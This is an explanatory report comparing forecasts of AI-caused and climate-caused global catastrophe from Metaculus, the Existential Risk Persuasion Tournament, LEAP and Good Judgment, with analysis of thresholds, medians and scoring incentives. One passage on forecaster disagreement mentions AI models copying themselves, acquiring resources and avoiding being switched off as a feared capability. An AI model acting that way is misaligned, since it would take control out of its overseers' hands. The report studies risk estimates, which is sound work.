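# Forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe and climate catastrophe

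## What the forecasts count as a catastrophe, and who makes them

Since 2018, several groups have tried to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) or climate change will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Some collect predictions from anyone who signs up to a website, while others recruit specialists or people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of the estimates rate AI as more likely than climate change to cause mass death or human extinction this century. But few groups asked about both dangers in the same way, and some asked about only one, so part of the gap between the AI and climate estimates may come from the wording of the questions.

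There are five main forecasting exercises. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, hosts the Ragnarök questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, and the forecasting company Good Judgment ran a climate project the same year. The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey, and the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models that opened in September 2026.

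### The thresholds

In nearly all of these exercises, a catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Metaculus also has a near-extinction category for catastrophes that go on to cut the population by at least 95% within 25 years. In the XPT, extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute.

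Near extinction is much further from extinction than it sounds. A 95% loss of today's 8.3 billion people would leave about 415 million, more than the population of the United States. A forecaster who thinks humanity would probably recover from such a loss should give near extinction a much higher probability than extinction.

The 10% threshold is also defined in different ways. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), the base question of the Metaculus series, asks about a fall in total population, so births offset deaths. The LEAP survey of May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asks whether more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period will have died by its end. In an ordinary year, roughly 60 million people die and 130 million are born. Read literally, LEAP's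 question therefore counts close to 300 million ordinary deaths over five years towards its threshold for a catastrophe from any cause. On Metaculus, a disaster spread over five years would have to offset population growth of some 350 million before the population fell at all. Probably few forecasters did this calculation.

### What the 10% line leaves out

Ten percent of today's population is over 800 million people, so reaching that threshold would take more than 160 million deaths a year for five years. Few imagined disasters are that large. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) sketch one of the gloomiest scenarios they can find, a great-power war in the 2030s with nuclear and biological weapons. They put its toll at 600 million or more, about ten times that of the Second World War, but 600 million deaths would still fall below the threshold.

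Climate change currently kills far fewer people than that. *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change* (Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) collects the main global estimates. Some come from attribution studies, which compare deaths in the real climate with the deaths expected without human-made warming. The others are older model projections.

| Estimate | Deaths a year | Over five years | Share of 800 million |
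|---|---|---|---|
| Five attribution studies, added up | 31,119 | about 156,000 | 0.02% |
| Projection for the year 2000 | 166,000 | 830,000 | 0.10% |
| Projection for 2030 | 241,227 | about 1.2 million | 0.15% |

The attribution total is incomplete. It covers malaria, dengue, extreme weather, smoke from fires, and heat in only 43 countries. Nobody has produced an attribution estimate for deaths from diarrhoeal disease or from malnutrition, which is the largest item in both projections. The projections are uncertain too. The 2030 range for child undernutrition runs from about 120,000 deaths avoided to 310,000 deaths caused. But even a hundred times the highest total in the table would give a five-year toll of only about 120 million, far below the threshold.

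Future warming could be far worse than present warming, and the harm is already growing. The Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report* (2026), the work of 146 experts, found larger health impacts over the past decade than over the one before, and called for governments to treat climate change as a global health emergency. But an emergency can last all century without meeting the forecasters' definition of a catastrophe. If climate change killed 10 million people a year for 75 years, 750 million people would die, but no more than 50 million in any five-year period. Someone who was certain of this future, and expected no other disaster, could honestly put the probability of a catastrophe at 0%.

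The rule affects AI forecasts too, but probably less. Hadshar reports that the XPT forecasters who took AI risk seriously wrote about engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, all of which could kill very large numbers of people quickly. The heat, hunger and displacement caused by climate change mostly build up over decades. Climate change would meet a lower threshold more easily than AI would. LEAP included a question about a smaller AI disaster, an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Climate change has already met that standard, because one study listed by Carlson and colleagues attributes 370 deaths in Switzerland to it in the summer of 2022.

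### Three ways to name a cause

Even when enough people die fast enough, somebody has to decide what killed them. Take 1,000 equally likely ways the century could go, with a catastrophe in 100 of them (all the numbers here are invented). In 2 of the 100, heat and famine do the killing unaided. In 8 more, failed harvests push nuclear powers into a war that they would otherwise have avoided. Climate change plays no part in the other 90. One and the same set of beliefs now gives several different answers:

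- "Climate change causes a catastrophe", meaning by itself: 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%.
- "Climate change is a necessary part of the cause": 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
- "If a catastrophe happens, climate change is the cause": 2 in 100, or 2%, if only the famines count, and 10% if the wars do as well.

The 10% figure is the probability of an outcome if a catastrophe happens, so it can't be compared directly with the other figures. Multiplying it by the chance of a catastrophe, which is also 10%, gives 1%, or five times the 0.2% estimate.

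Forecasters use all three forms. Good Judgment Open's *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022), from the company's public website, uses the "necessary part" form. It borrows the INUS condition from philosophy, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient. In the example, failed harvests alone do not kill 10% of humanity, and other events could have started a nuclear war, but this war needed the failed harvests. Tamay uses the conditional form in *Ragnarök Question Series*, asking whether a catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to human-made climate change or to geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale interference with the climate. This groups warming with a possible remedy for it.

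The wording for AI tends to be narrower. The XPT question was whether AI would "cause" extinction, with no mention of AI being a necessary part of the cause, and LEAP specified a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". Good Judgment's wording therefore makes it easier to attribute a catastrophe to climate change, which works against the effect of the 10% threshold. The net effect is hard to judge and will differ between pairs of figures.

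A catastrophe can also have more than one necessary cause. If failed harvests start a war and one side fights it with a pathogen designed by AI, both climate change and AI were necessary, and their shares of the blame add up to more than 100%. LEAP's respondents disagreed about this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who gave AI a large share of the total risk argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. Two people could disagree in this way and still agree on how likely each sequence of events is.

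### Who makes the forecasts

Anyone can register on Metaculus and make forecasts, and the site publishes a running summary of its users' answers, called the community prediction. The site opened in 2015, so its users' record on settled questions cannot include forecasts made more than about eleven years ahead. Each question also has a different group of forecasters. Tamay's base question has 398 and the question on climate change as the cause has 261, and the 261 may not all be among the 398.

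Superforecasters are generalists who have predicted events more accurately than most people, usually on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. Their record is the reason to ask them, but it comes almost entirely from familiar kinds of events, such as elections, and they have had no feedback on forecasts of extinction. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical subjects such as AI, to long-range forecasts or to events unlike those of the past.

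Domain experts, such as AI researchers or climate scientists, know the mechanisms better than superforecasters do, but most have no forecasting record. They may also have chosen to study a danger because they already thought it serious. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director left open both the possibility that superforecasters know too little about the subject and the possibility that experts are biased towards high estimates. Expertise in one risk also doesn't carry over to others, so an AI researcher has no special knowledge of famine.

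AI models are the newest forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores them on questions about future events, which gives them a measurable record, but again a short-range one. In October 2025 the institute said that it keeps new models off the ranking for 50 days, because accuracy over very short periods does not always indicate general forecasting ability. The models are also unlikely to be an independent check on human forecasters, because they learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about AI risk and very probably some of the earlier forecasts.

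### Medians and very small probabilities

Most of these exercises report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 60%, the median is 1%, but the mean is nearly 13% because of the one person who said 60%. The two also differ in real forecasts, such as those on Tamay's question about climate change as the cause, where the median is 5% and the mean is 18.5%.

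The median would be 1% whether the most worried of the five had said 3% or 99%, so it can hide a minority who think disaster is likely. That minority may matter to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. Also, dividing a group's median for an AI catastrophe by its median for any catastrophe may not give the typical member's view of AI's share of the risk, so LEAP's analysts calculated the ratio for each respondent first.

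No way of summarizing forecasts can correct poor estimates, and people are bad at estimating very small probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events, and that the figures could be too high or too low. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that, in a survey of the public connected with the XPT, people who gave odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. One of the institute's employees replied that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, who already had considered views or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could still exceed the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

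### Questions that nobody can check in time

Forecasting tournaments usually encourage honest forecasts by scoring them once the outcomes are known. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 5% scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does. Over many questions, forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

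Tamay's base question resolves on 2 January 2100, when most of the people who answered it will be dead and the website may be gone. The scoring also encourages forecasters to understate the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to reward a correct prediction of it. A player who cared only about points would always answer as close to zero as the site allows. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 1% will score 0.0001 and one who said 5% will score 0.0025, but a single century is weak evidence about which of them judged the risk better.

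Good Judgment Open dealt with the problem by telling forecasters on its question page that their answers might be evaluated in years to come but would not be scored. Karger and colleagues proposed two ways to score forecasters instead. The first is to find short-run events that would be early signs of a long-run danger, and to score forecasts of those. The second is reciprocal scoring, in which the organisers divide proven forecasters at random into teams, and each team predicts the median answer of another. That answer is available within days, so the organisers can pay for accuracy straight away. If the teams cannot collude, and each expects the other to study the question seriously, the best way to predict the other team's answer is to work out the true one.

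The XPT used a version of reciprocal scoring for its questions about dates after 2030. The weakness of this method is that a team can score well by knowing how its peers think, so it rewards mistakes that everyone shares. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to be accurate about the near future, but it is unknown whether they are any better at forecasting the year 2100.

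## Metaculus's Ragnarök questions

The Ragnarök series, which Tamay Besiroglu started on Metaculus in October 2018, is the oldest of the five exercises. Its questions are still open, so the estimates change as people join or revise their forecasts.

None of these questions asks outright for the chance that AI or climate change will cause a catastrophe. A reader has to build that number from three answers:

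1. Will there be a catastrophe from any cause by 2100?
2. If there is one, will AI (or climate change, or some other danger) be the cause?
3. If that cause produces a catastrophe, will it go on to near extinction?

Tamay, in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, multiplies them together. For AI:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(any catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, if there is a catastrophe)

P(AI near extinction) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(near extinction, if AI causes a catastrophe)

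### What the community prediction implies

The figures for every step have to come from about the same date, and September 2024 is a good choice. Tamay's base question stood at 30% that month. The share for AI was 35%, based on 368 forecasters' answers to Tamay's question about AI as the cause, and the share for climate change or geoengineering was 5%.

| Step | AI | Climate change or geoengineering |
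|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 30% | 30% |
| This is the cause, if there is a catastrophe | 35% | 5% |
| **Catastrophe from this cause** | **10.5%** | **1.5%** |
| Near extinction, if this causes a catastrophe | 65% | 1% |
| **Near extinction from this cause** | **6.8%** | **0.015%** |

Metaculus users therefore considered AI seven times as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe, and about 450 times as likely to cause near extinction. The second ratio is much larger because, in answering the third question, they predicted that most AI catastrophes would go on to kill nearly everyone but hardly any climate catastrophes would.

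Both gaps have since narrowed. By late October 2025, the chance of any catastrophe had risen to 35% on Tamay's base question, which had 413 forecasters. The AI share fell to 25% by June 2026, when Tamay's question had 468 forecasters. The climate share had reached 10% by about June 2025, according to a figure shown beside Tamay's question on nuclear war. The chance of near extinction after an AI catastrophe fell the most, from 68% in mid-October 2024 to 22% in August 2025, before rising to 30% in October 2025. The chance of near extinction after a climate catastrophe stayed at 1%.

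Multiplying the newest values gives about 8.8% for an AI catastrophe and 2.6% for AI near extinction, compared with 3.5% and 0.035% for climate change. These estimates are rough because the inputs are up to a year apart. On these numbers, AI is two and a half times as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe and 75 times as likely to cause near extinction.

Metaculus users may not have become calmer about AI, and it would be odd if they had during two years of very fast AI progress. Tamay's question on near extinction after an AI catastrophe had 226 forecasters in mid-October 2024 and 304 a year later. If all 78 newcomers answered 30% or less, and 74 of the original forecasters already had, an ordinary median would fall from 68% to about 30% without anyone changing their mind. Metaculus's community prediction can move even more easily because it gives recent forecasts more weight.

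The climate share fluctuates just as much. It went from 5% in September 2024 to 9% in December, while the number of forecasters on Tamay's question rose from 261 to 265. A change of a few points in one of these figures is therefore weak evidence of what the wider group believes. The forecasters behind each median also disagree a great deal. In about March 2025, when the AI share was 30%, Metaculus showed a range of 10% to 66.6% around it on Tamay's question.

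### Weighting forecasters by their record

Metaculus has produced a second summary, the Metaculus Prediction, which it describes as weighting forecasts by past performance and then "extremising" the combined forecast, which means pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. Tamay (2021), in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, used these weighted forecasts for the same chain of questions and has updated the results twice. The February 2021 figures come from the first version.

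| Date | AI catastrophe | AI near extinction | Climate catastrophe | Climate near extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 3.99% | 1.88% | 1.71% | 0.02% |
| June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 0.51% | 0.01% |
| September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Both AI estimates roughly doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. ChatGPT came out between those dates and may have contributed to the increase. The estimate for nuclear war also rose, from 1.87% to 2.86%, while the estimate for engineered pathogens fell from 2.21% to 1.52%. In June 2022, forecasters considered nuclear war and engineered pathogens each slightly more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. By September 2023, they considered AI more than twice as likely as either.

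The text around the table is out of date. It puts the total risk at about 17% for a catastrophe and 1.9% for near extinction, assuming the causes are independent. The same calculation on the September 2023 figures gives about 12.2% and 3.7%. The 1.9% total matches the June 2022 table, from before the AI figure doubled. The text also describes AI as at least five times as likely to cause near extinction as all the other risks combined, and on the September 2023 figures the ratio is more than twelve.

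Tamay acknowledges that independence is a doubtful assumption, because one disaster can make another more likely. The assumption makes very little difference to the estimate for near extinction in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, where Tamay got 3.67% by adding up the causes' probabilities and 3.64% by treating the causes as independent.

### Why climate change gets both 1.5% and 0.00%

The community figure of 1.5% and the weighted figure of 0.00% are a year apart, but the climate share in the community prediction was about 5% both before and after the weighted table came out. So the difference between the two figures must come mostly from how Metaculus combines the forecasts.

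A fairer comparison is possible for 2022. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) applied the chain to the community predictions that October, four months after Tamay's June update.

| 2022 figures | Community prediction (October) | Weighted by record (June) |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 9.6% | 3.06% |
| AI near extinction | 7.2% | 1.56% |
| Climate catastrophe | 1.6% | 0.51% |
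| Climate near extinction | 0.016% | 0.01% |

In 2022, weighting cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe this century to about a third of the unweighted estimate, for both AI and climate change. The estimate for AI was therefore six times the estimate for climate change with or without weighting.

By September 2023, that agreement had disappeared. The table listed the weighted chance of a climate catastrophe as 0.00%, so it must have been below 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If the chance of any catastrophe was around 12%, climate change's share of it had to be under 0.04%. The community's estimate of that share was about 5%, more than a hundred times higher.

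Good forecasters may simply have given very low answers, but extremizing probably lowered the result further. According to Tamay, Metaculus extremizes when many forecasters with strong records agree. Suppose several of them put the climate share at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. If each relied on different evidence, all the evidence together should justify a lower number than any one of them gave. A formula that squared the odds (an invented one, to show the effect) would turn 1 to 49 into 1 to 2,401, or about 0.04%, which is roughly the level at which the table would show zero.

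The argument for extremizing is much weaker here than for an election. People forecasting the year 2100 have mostly read the same few arguments, so their agreement adds little evidence. The weights are also less reliable here, because forecasters earned them on short-range questions, a limitation Tamay acknowledges. Tamay's note on the 2023 update discusses AI, pathogens and nuclear war, but does not explain the zero for climate change. It is reasonable to conclude that Metaculus's better forecasters put the climate risk well below 1.5%, but not that they had ruled it out or that anyone can tell 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 1,000 this far ahead.

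### Whether the answers fit together

Multiplying the three answers is risky because the questions drew different groups of forecasters, who may not have had the whole chain in mind. In December 2024, Tamay's question about "other risks" had 30 forecasters, while the AI question had about 380. Tamay also suspects that the people most worried about global catastrophes are the most likely to forecast them and to keep their forecasts up to date.

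Grilo found that the 2022 community predictions contradicted each other. They implied a 7.2% chance of near extinction from AI, but only a 4.16% chance of near extinction from any cause, including AI. Either the AI figure is at least 3 percentage points too high or the total is too low, and the predictions alone don't show which.

The shares don't add up properly either. In the winter of 2024–25, the community gave AI 36.9%, nuclear war 30%, "other risks" 20.6%, climate change or geoengineering 9% and nanotechnology 3%. These total 99.5%, leaving half a percentage point for all pandemics, natural or engineered. Nobody on Metaculus seems to believe that pandemics are so unlikely to be the cause. The mismatch arises partly because Metaculus does not force the medians of separate questions to sum to 100%.

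A total above 100% is not necessarily a mistake. A reader of Tamay's post pointed out that there could be two catastrophes, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060, and the questions do not seem to be limited to the first. Catastrophes with more than one cause also push the total up. If all the shares are too high by the same proportion, scaling them down would lower the AI and climate figures without changing the ratio between them, but the excess may not be spread that evenly.

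Using the median instead of the mean matters more for the comparison with climate change. The mean climate share was 18.5%, far above the median, and the mean chance of near extinction after a climate catastrophe was 6.6%, compared with a median of 1%. The means and medians for AI were much closer to each other.

| Autumn 2024, with 30% for any catastrophe | AI | Climate change or geoengineering | AI risk divided by climate risk |
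|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, from medians | 10.5% | 1.5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe, from means | 12.1% | 5.6% | 2 |
| Near extinction, from medians | 6.8% | 0.015% | 455 |
| Near extinction, from means | 7.2% | 0.37% | 20 |

A few jokes or careless answers can distort a mean, so the lower ratios are not necessarily better. AI catastrophe gets the higher estimate on either measure, but the ratio of several hundred to one depends on setting aside a minority who are very worried about the climate.

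The wording of the questions also makes AI look less dangerous relative to climate change than a broader AI question and a narrower climate question would. The climate question includes geoengineering, so its figure should be at least as high as one for warming alone. The AI question covers an AI "failure-mode", which seems to exclude people deliberately using a working AI system to kill. If terrorists made a pathogen with AI's help, many forecasters would presumably count it under biotechnology.

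Grilo estimated the chance of extinction by combining Metaculus's forecasts of near extinction with guesses about how well survivors would recover. The estimates were 2.84% for AI, based on a 7.2% chance of near extinction, and 0.0106% for climate change. The climate figure is about a tenth of the existential risk from climate change that the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice*. Grilo's calculation assumes, among other things, that every death toll between 95% and 100% is equally likely, so the results are better treated as an illustration than as Metaculus's forecast of extinction.

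### Whether users gain by forecasting survival

Commenters on Tamay's post argued in February 2021 about whether the forecasts were honest. Linch quoted a half-joking recommendation from a Metaculus comment to give extinction the lowest possible probability in order to win points. Linch thought some forecasters took this seriously, or were flippant about the long-range questions for other reasons, and advised people to rely more on other sources.

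Another reader, Pablo, replied that points awarded in 2100 should motivate almost nobody. Pablo later roughly estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist then, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive, and a 15% chance that such a user will still care. Multiplied together, these give about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the points will matter to a given user, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the incentive they create. Linch answered that survival was somewhat more likely than Pablo estimated, because the events that would keep users alive are correlated. Pablo accepted that the incentive could be a problem on questions that resolve sooner.

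The forecasts mostly support Pablo. If Metaculus users were forecasting to earn points, they would put the chance of any catastrophe close to zero, but they put it at 30% to 35%. They would also have no reason to put the chance of near extinction after an AI catastrophe at 65% or 68%, since few of them could expect to survive to collect the points. It is harder to rule out that points influenced the weighted forecasts, which are lower and give the most influence to users with the best records. Those users may care more about points than most people do.

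If points did influence the answers, they would affect the second question differently. Metaculus cancels a conditional question, without scoring anyone, if its condition is never met. A user who names AI as the cause can therefore win points only if a catastrophe happens and the website survives it. That would favour answers such as climate change, which the crowd expects most people to survive, and would make the AI share too low.

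If points in 2100 are too remote to tempt anyone into cheating, as Pablo replied, they also give forecasters little reason to spend a week on the question when they can enter a number in a few seconds.

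## Superforecasters and experts in 2022: a tournament on AI and a project on climate

The XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, gave people stronger incentives than Metaculus did to work hard on their answers. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade each other, and those who did this well earned bonuses.

Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the same post lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI question. Williams, in another summary written with the institute, reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which is consistent with that count. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and Karger recalled "10ish" nuclear experts in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. That leaves roughly 40 experts for climate change, biology and everything else.

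The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Also in the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. There was some selection in the other direction too. Karger said that three superforecasters had declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers.

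### How the tournament worked

The forecasters went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

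Participants explained their answers at every stage, writing more than five million words in total, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. For the reciprocal scoring, each person gave their own forecast and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters.

These are the median forecasts for 2100. The expert figures for AI come only from the AI specialists, and those for any cause come from all the experts.

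| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice their figure for AI, but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Both they and the AI experts placed nearly all of the AI risk after 2030. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.01%, and the experts put it at 0.35%. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

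### Why the AI experts were more worried

The two groups agreed more about AI's abilities than about its dangers. The experts predicted that an advanced AI system would exist by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. They differed far more over the consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. He thought many colleagues had seen AI overhyped for decades and assumed that it was happening again.

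Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance it gave to extinction if a catastrophe occurred. The result was 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These figures are fairly close, so the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and less about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction.

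The teams' written arguments, as Hadshar summarizes them, fit this. The sceptics mostly argued that extinction would be logistically difficult. Two million people live in the Sahara, and about ten thousand belong to peoples with no outside contact. An AI would have to hunt them down to get below 5,000 survivors, even though they would be no threat to it. This is a good argument against extinction, but not against a catastrophe, which could leave 90% of humanity alive.

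Much of the argument about catastrophe concerned how people would act. Sceptics expected governments to regulate AI, engineers to keep a human in charge of weapons, and armies to fight back if those safeguards failed. The worried forecasters replied that institutions would hand over control because AI was faster and cheaper, that safety research was falling behind, and that one careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe. These judgements are as much about politics and institutions as about computers, so AI specialists aren't obviously better at making them. But the specialists should be better at judging how hard a system would be to control, which is a technical question.

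After the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the estimated chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. The experts' estimate was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same technology. The increases may be misleading because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not specify AI as the cause of extinction, and 1% and 6% are exactly what the two groups had given for extinction from any cause.

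The experts' higher figures don't seem to come from a general difficulty with small numbers. Karger reported that both groups gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record gives some idea of the frequency. For extinction from nuclear weapons, where there is no such record, the specialists said about 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%.

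Earlier forecasts may have influenced everyone. One commenter on Hadshar's post counted seven estimates in the background material on AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number. A participant who had put AI extinction at 22% suspected the opposite effect, that people were reluctant to go above Toby Ord's 10% because they treated it as the extreme position.

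### Why so few people changed their minds

Before the tournament, the institute expected argument to change forecasters' views, as it recalled in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Few forecasters revised their views, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme answers about the distant future but not the near future.

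Participants offered more mundane explanations. The discussion took place in comment threads, and one participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by then. Another described "tribal stubbornness" between teams. Some forecasters made little effort. One participant recalled a teammate who said that only God could end the world. Another saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

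The Forecasting Research Institute tested the idea that people had not engaged enough with the subject. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and Karger estimated that they each spent 50 to 100 hours on the project. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. In the results, published in 2024, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. That gap is far wider than the one in the XPT, but only because the organisers chose people from the two ends. Karger's evidence against the lack-of-effort explanation is that each side came to understand the other's arguments but barely changed its estimates.

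The 22 participants also looked for events before 2030 that would resolve their disagreement. The best one they found would, on average, narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. The event that would most change the worried group's estimate was an independent evaluator finding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their own estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

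The two sides were surprisingly close over a longer period. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Both also thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. So most of the sceptics' optimism about this century seems to be a belief that the danger will come later, which is much less reassuring than a belief that AI is safe.

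### Whether to trust those who predicted others well

Forecasters who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower risks. The difference was largest among the AI experts.

| AI risk by 2100 | Superforecasters, all | Superforecasters, top fifth | AI experts, all | AI experts, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the future, the experts' 12% should count for much less. But the top fifth of the experts was only five people. The superforecasters' better scores also came entirely from predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

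People tend to assume that others see roughly what they see, so anyone with an unusual view will probably predict the group's views badly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk did overestimate other participants' forecasts, but this is not much evidence that they misjudged AI.

Despite their low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks.

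### What the tournament asked about climate change

Hadshar's table of results has rows for AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, natural disasters and all causes together, but none for climate change. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had expected climate change to come first and asked where it was. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's 172 questions included some on climate, but they were on topics such as surface temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the share of solar and wind power, none of which gives a death toll.

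It is tempting to work out a climate figure by subtraction, using the superforecasters' medians.

| Superforecasters, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.004% |
| **Sum of these** | **7.98%** | **0.47%** |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |
| **Left over** | **1.07 points** | **0.53 points** |

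Neither remainder is an estimate of climate risk. The institute asked about the total as a separate question and took the pathogen figures from a survey after the tournament. Medians don't add up in any case. Suppose three people each believe that only AI, nuclear war and pathogens could cause a catastrophe (again, the numbers are invented):

| | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
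| First person | 6% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Second person | 1% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| Third person | 1% | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| **Median** | **1%** | **1%** | **1%** | **8%** |

The medians for the three dangers add up to 3%, which seems to leave 5 points for other dangers, although nobody in the group believes there are any. The real forecasters were more alike than this. Those who gave high figures for one danger tended to give high figures for the others, which makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it.

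The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2050 at 0.3%. Their forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes add up to 0.04%, and pathogens should add no more than 0.012%, their forecast for the whole century. That would leave more than 80% of the risk without a named cause. They probably gave a round number for the total and much finer ones for the parts, since it is hard to believe that they feared some unnamed danger, whether climate change or anything else, more than four times as much as all the named ones combined.

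Even a sound remainder would include every other danger, from nanotechnology to things nobody has thought of. It would also exclude any nuclear war that began with failed harvests, which would already be counted in the nuclear row. So the true climate figure could be lower or higher than the remainder.

Williams reports that both groups saw about a 6% chance that, at some point before 2100, world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years. A loss that large would probably kill far more than a tenth of humanity. Most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, and some mentioned climate change, AI or a biological disaster. If nuclear war is more likely than climate change to be the cause, climate change can account for at most half of the 6%, or 3%. That limit covers only disasters that destroy harvests suddenly.

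### Good Judgment's climate project

Superforecasters did answer a question about climate change and extinction that year, in a different project. The Forethought Foundation commissioned the project to accompany the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, according to a summary titled *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change*. The full results are in Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022). Fifty-one superforecasters made 1,377 forecasts on 22 questions. Ten specialists advised them halfway through, and a "red team" of superforecasters who made no forecasts provided criticism.

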